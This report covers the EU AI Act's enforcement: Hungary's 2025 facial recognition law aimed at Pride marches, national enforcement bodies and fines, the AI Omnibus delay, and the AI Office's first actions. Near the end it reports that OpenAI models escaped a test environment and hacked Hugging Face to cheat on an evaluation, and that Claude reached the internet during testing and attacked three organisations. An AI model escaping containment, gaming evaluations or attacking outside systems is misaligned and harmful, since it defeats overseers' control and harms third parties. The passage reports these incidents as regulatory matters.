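On 18 March 2025, Hungary's parliament passed three amendments within 24 hours. They banned assemblies that "depict or promote" homosexuality, in the words of a 2021 child protection law, and made attendance an infraction punishable by a fine. They also let police use facial recognition for every infraction, including jaywalking. Previously, police could use it only for infractions that could carry a custodial sentence.

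EDRi, ECNL and two civil liberties groups responded with a legal analysis, which they announced in ECNL's *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* (2025). The full text is EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary*. According to the groups, police send a still image directly to a forensic institute's computer, which compares the face with templates made from identity cards, passports and driving licences and returns the five closest matches. An officer then decides which of them, if any, is the suspect, but the institute's standard procedure requires two experts to confirm a match independently.

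EDRi and its partners argue that Hungarian police can be carrying out live identification even if they search still images. The Act's definition covers identification "without a significant delay" and includes short delays so that nobody can evade the ban. The Commission's guidelines treat a delay as significant at least once the person has probably left the place. Because a march lasts for hours, police who film it, extract an image and search for a match straight away could identify marchers before they leave the street.

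The groups also had to show that fining someone for an infraction is law enforcement, because the ban refers to criminal offences. They point out that Hungarian law puts data processing for infractions under its police data rules, that European courts have treated some minor offences as criminal, and that organising a banned assembly is a crime in Hungary. They add that any other reading would give people less protection when suspected of something trivial. None of the exceptions to the ban could apply.

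The second argument is convincing, but the first depends on how police use the system, which the groups did not know. They had filed a freedom of information request and asked the AI Office to obtain the details. They also argue that the Hungarian law is unlawful because it does not rule out live use, but Article 5 bans the use of live identification, and passing a law that leaves room for it is not using it. The law does lack the safeguards that the Act requires of any national law permitting live identification.

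The Commission responded cautiously in public. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it would not hesitate to act to uphold EU law, according to heise online's *Pride parades*. A spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that legality under the Act would depend on whether police identified people live or afterwards. Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* reports that Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for Parliament, thought Hungary's law appeared to enable banned live surveillance. Civil society groups asked for infringement proceedings over Article 5, and EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* warned that inaction would embolden other governments.

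Hungary made attending a march an offence and gave police a tool for searching images. It did not need the national security exemption or any of the exceptions for serious crime, because the ban on live use would not apply if police waited until the march was over, and the Act's rules on recordings were not yet in force. The case therefore supports the objection to the looser rules on recordings more than the objection to the exceptions for live use. Data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still applied, and the groups argued that Hungary had breached both.

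Hungary's Supreme Court upheld the bans on the marches. Budapest Pride took place anyway in June 2025, with an estimated quarter of a million people, and police did not intervene, according to Robson's *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures* (2026). In April 2026 the EU's Court of Justice found that the relevant clause of the child protection law violated EU law, though the ruling did not depend on the AI Act. Prosecutors cited the Court of Justice when they dropped charges against Budapest's mayor, according to XpatLoop's *NGOs Call for Repeal of Laws that Prevent Pride Parades in Hungary* (2026).

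A new government took office in May 2026, and police let that year's march go ahead although the ban was still law. Szabolcs Hegyi of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union suspected they did so because of the change of government, according to *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* (Czene, 2026). On 13 October parliament repealed the "promotion" clause by 139 votes to 51, according to *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* (Bayer, 2026).

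The wider power to use facial recognition remained in force after the government that introduced it left office. HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő jogszabályok visszavonását* (2026) reports that Hungarian rights groups were still asking for its repeal in June 2026. They also wanted a public consultation on how serious an offence should be before police may use the technology. Robson's account of the October vote mentions no change to that power.

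## How did Penfrat and EDRi expect the Act to be enforced, and what has happened?

EDRi wanted strong, independent authorities that would act quickly against unlawful uses of AI. Penfrat, writing about other EU technology laws, warned that large companies would try to delay and weaken rules they disliked. The EU has since postponed most of the AI Act's high-risk rules by 16 months. Enforcement against the developers of general-purpose models started on time, but by early December 2026 the Commission had announced only requests for information.

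### Who enforces the Act

National authorities do most of the enforcement. Each member state appoints market surveillance authorities, which supervise AI systems and can demand documents, order a provider to correct or withdraw a system, and impose fines. Germany's lead authority is the Federal Network Agency, according to the compliance guide *Market Surveillance (EU AI Act)*. Member states must generally appoint a data protection authority, or a body with similar independence, to supervise police and migration uses.

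The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Equality bodies, ombudspersons and other bodies that protect fundamental rights cannot fine anyone under the Act, but they can ask for the documentation of a high-risk system when they need it for their work.

Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the Act's rules on complaints and fines. The maximum fine is whichever of the two figures is higher, or the lower one for small companies:

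| Breach | Maximum fine | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned system | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover | National authorities |
| Most other duties, including the high-risk rules | €15 million or 3% | National authorities |
| Giving authorities false or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% | National authorities |
| Rules for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | Commission |

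Each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined. A police force that used banned live facial recognition might therefore have to stop but pay no fine. This weakens enforcement in the area that worries EDRi most.

Member states were also slow to set up the system. They had until 2 August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would be their single contact point. Only eight had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. EDRi had been asking for strong supervisory authorities since the Act entered into force, and governments fell well short of that.

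### What an affected person can do

The Act offers two remedies. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer to explain a decision that relied on a listed high-risk system, if the decision significantly affects them and they believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected job applicant could ask what part a ranking tool played and what the main elements of the decision were, but Article 86 gives them no right to a new decision. The right to an explanation will probably mean little before December 2027, because the rules classifying listed systems as high-risk start only then.

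Public interest organisations can lodge complaints under the Act, although the coalition objected that they could not. *Recital 170* of the Act's preamble, in the European Commission's official copy, gives this right to "any natural or legal person", which includes a digital rights group. The law firm Steptoe reads the Act the same way in *EU AI Act Decoded*, but notes that it gives people fewer rights than the GDPR does.

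The objection still holds in part, because the AI Act itself lacks two rights that people have under the GDPR. Under the GDPR, they can authorise a non-profit group to complain on their behalf, and can go to court if the data protection authority ignores the complaint. Under the AI Act, a group that reports a discriminatory welfare system depends on the authority's willingness to act.

### Penfrat on companies that resist regulation

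In March 2024, the week before Parliament approved the AI Act, Penfrat wrote about enforcement of the EU's platform laws, the DSA and the DMA. *Delay, depress, destroy* accused companies such as Apple, Amazon, Meta and TikTok of undermining both laws through lawsuits and "malicious compliance", which means following the letter of a rule in a way that defeats its purpose. Penfrat wrote that industry associations had praised the laws in 2022 and that it was time for the companies to "stop pouting". The article urged the Commission to stand firm and promised that digital rights groups would help.

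"Meta and X are going rogue", a later piece that EDRi lists among Penfrat's, called for "stringent enforcement" of EU technology laws as the owners of the largest American platforms moved closer to the Trump administration. It also argued that enforcement would not solve the main problem, which was these companies' hold over Europe's institutions. To solve it, Europe would have to invest in independent alternatives.

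More than a year after the first article, EDRi complained in *Why Europe’s new tech laws have the world on edge* that enforcement of the DSA and DMA seemed to have "slowed down to a trickle". But enforcement has continued, and Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under the DMA in July 2026, and that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

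None of this was a forecast about the AI Act. Companies fought the DSA and DMA mainly in court and through how they complied, but the AI Act's high-risk rules had not begun to apply, so anyone who wanted to weaken them could still try to change the law.

### The first anniversary

In its August 2025 assessment of the Act's first year, EDRi wrote that some lawmakers were "seemingly caving" to technology lobbies, backed by the Trump administration, that wanted the Act postponed or paused. The Commission proposed a postponement less than four months later. EDRi had predicted this correctly, though the prediction was not difficult because the campaign for a delay was already public.

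In the same assessment, EDRi also blamed the EU for not intervening over Hungary's facial recognition law. It complained that interested groups had only four weeks to comment on the guidelines explaining the bans, and that industry had too much influence over technical standards and the code of practice for general-purpose models. It cited a complaint to the European Ombudsman by two lobbying watchdogs, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. The watchdogs objected that two consultancies the Commission had hired to help draft AI rules had a commercial interest in the AI market.

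The complaint does not prove that the consultancies influenced the rules. EDRi criticised the process, and the four-week consultation was short, but it did not lead to the outcome EDRi feared. EDRi was pleased with one result, the guidelines on the bans, which it thought generally put fundamental rights first and closed a loophole that might have let governments claim national security without a credible reason.

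### Why the Commission wanted a delay

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The same day, Penfrat mocked it on the social network Mastodon for letting high-risk systems run before the safeguards applied. The post is the closest Penfrat has come to a public verdict on the AI Act. It described the proposal's effect correctly, but high-risk systems were already in use without the Act's safeguards, so the delay prolonged an existing gap.

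According to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, the dates were delayed because companies needed the technical standards first. Without standards, each provider would have had to interpret the Act's general requirements. Different authorities might then have judged the same product differently, and small companies would have struggled to pay for legal advice.

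EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) replies that the Commission should have provided guidance, resources and timely standards instead of reopening the law. This is partly right, because the Commission was late too. The Act required it to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by February 2026, but it released only a draft, and not until May. By the time of the proposal, however, it was too late to prepare better. The standards bodies had already missed their deadline, and companies would probably have had to comply in August 2026 without finished standards. Some delay was therefore defensible. But the lack of standards does not explain why the AI Omnibus also permanently reduced transparency, since those changes had nothing to do with timing.

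### What the AI Omnibus changed

Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026. EDRi and eight other groups asked both to reject it, but Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to Pisonero Hernández, the conservative ECR group announced that it would abstain because the changes did not go far enough, and the liberal Renew group and two groups further to the right also wanted more simplification, so the abstentions do not show that EDRi had much hidden support. The Greens and the Left came closest to EDRi's position, complaining that the EU had "yielded to blackmail". The amended Act is dated 27 July 2026, less than a week before most of the high-risk rules would have started.

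The main changes, according to EDRi's analysis of June 2026 and the text of the original Act, were these:

| Subject | Act of 2024 | After the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment | Rules start in August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Listed systems that providers declare not high-risk | Public entry includes the reasons and the countries of sale | Public entry still required, without those details |
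| AI in machinery | High-risk rules of the AI Act | Mainly machinery law |
| Fundamental rights bodies | Request documents themselves | Obtain them through the market surveillance authority |
| Training staff to understand AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must support it; governments and the Commission take on more of the task |
| Sensitive data used to detect bias | Providers of high-risk systems, under conditions | Also deployers and providers of other systems and models, under conditions |
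| Simplified paperwork | Small and medium-sized companies | Also companies with up to about 750 employees |
| Sexual images of people without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | AI systems for generating them banned from 2 December 2026 |

Even after the delay ends on 2 December 2027, a system put on the market before that date may escape most of the high-risk duties unless its provider changes it substantially. EDRi warns that this rewards companies for selling early. In November 2027, a company could release a tool for ranking job candidates, and employers could use it for years without the safeguards as long as the company left its design largely unchanged. Systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. The original Act had a similar exception for older systems, but the AI Omnibus gave companies 16 more months to use it.

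The public register is a partial success for EDRi. Civil society groups campaigned against the Commission's plan to abolish the entry for systems that providers exempt under Article 6(3), and the entry survived. But it is less useful now that it no longer requires the provider's reasons, which were the part an outsider could have checked. A journalist can still find out that a company considers its recruitment tool harmless, but has to ask the company or an authority why.

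EDRi's objection on machinery concerns workers. AI built into a factory machine can set the pace of work or monitor the person operating it, and machinery law deals with physical safety better than with surveillance or discrimination. EDRi blames pressure from industry and the German government for the change. EDRi is a party to the dispute, but its account is more specific than the coalition's earlier complaint about "heavy industry lobbying". The AI Act's list of high-risk uses still covers software for monitoring and evaluating workers, so workers keep some protection under the Act. The difficult cases will be functions that a manufacturer describes as optimisation or quality control.

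Fundamental rights impact assessments also survived. Deployers can now refer to parts of the data protection assessment they have already written, which EDRi accepts where the two overlap. It fears that some deployers will reuse the old document and skip the rest of the fundamental rights assessment. For example, a data protection assessment for welfare software might cover who can see claimants' records but not whether the software wrongly cuts off people with irregular incomes.

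EDRi criticised the new ban, a measure against severe abuse that followed a scandal over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok. It accepted that the harm was real but thought the wording could also affect consenting adults, sex workers and sexual health information. It argued that the EU should have used the Act's own annual procedure for reviewing the bans, with proper consultation. The argument about drafting is reasonable, but using that procedure would have meant waiting longer for a ban. The Greens and the Left, who opposed reopening the Act, welcomed the new ban.

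EDRi was most concerned about the precedent. If companies can get rules changed before they apply, it argued, implementation becomes a second round of lawmaking. It also complained that the Commission had consulted industry in "reality check" discussions without making proper use of the Act's Advisory Forum, which includes civil society groups. The Forum did not hold its second meeting until 16 November 2026 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), months after the AI Omnibus had become law. This supports EDRi's complaint about the process. It also fits the pattern of delay that Penfrat had described for the DSA and DMA, although here late standards and unprepared governments partly caused the delay.

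### The AI Office since August 2026

Some rules did start on time. The transparency duties for chatbots have applied since 2 August 2026. Deployers must also label deepfakes and tell people when emotion recognition is used on them, with some exceptions. The Commission can now also enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models, order changes, have a model withdrawn from the market and impose fines.

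The AI Office has few people for this. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget. SaferAI was one of the groups that called on the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI wanted the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years".

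The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, considers the requests a clear change from the previous year's cooperative approach. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. A company that does not answer can get a second request and then a fine.

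Two incidents that summer were harder for the AI Office to deal with. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The AI Office questioned both companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In November the office asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU.

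It is unclear whether the Act covers these events, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), they also said that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

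The EU insists the Act is strong enough because companies must assess and reduce risks or face large fines and even bans, according to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). Four months in, the AI Office has been more active than EDRi's record of the first year suggested it would be, but it has not yet tested the threat of fines and bans against a company that resists.

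The AI Office's work also does little for the people EDRi worries about most. The office supervises the companies behind general-purpose models. A migrant assessed by a border agency or a claimant assessed by a municipality depends mainly on national authorities and on high-risk rules that do not yet apply. For the municipality, the office has at least drafted the impact assessment template that EDRi hoped would prevent shortcuts. According to Uuk, deployers will have to use the final version once the assessment duty applies in December 2027, and the Commission is taking comments on the draft until 15 January 2027.
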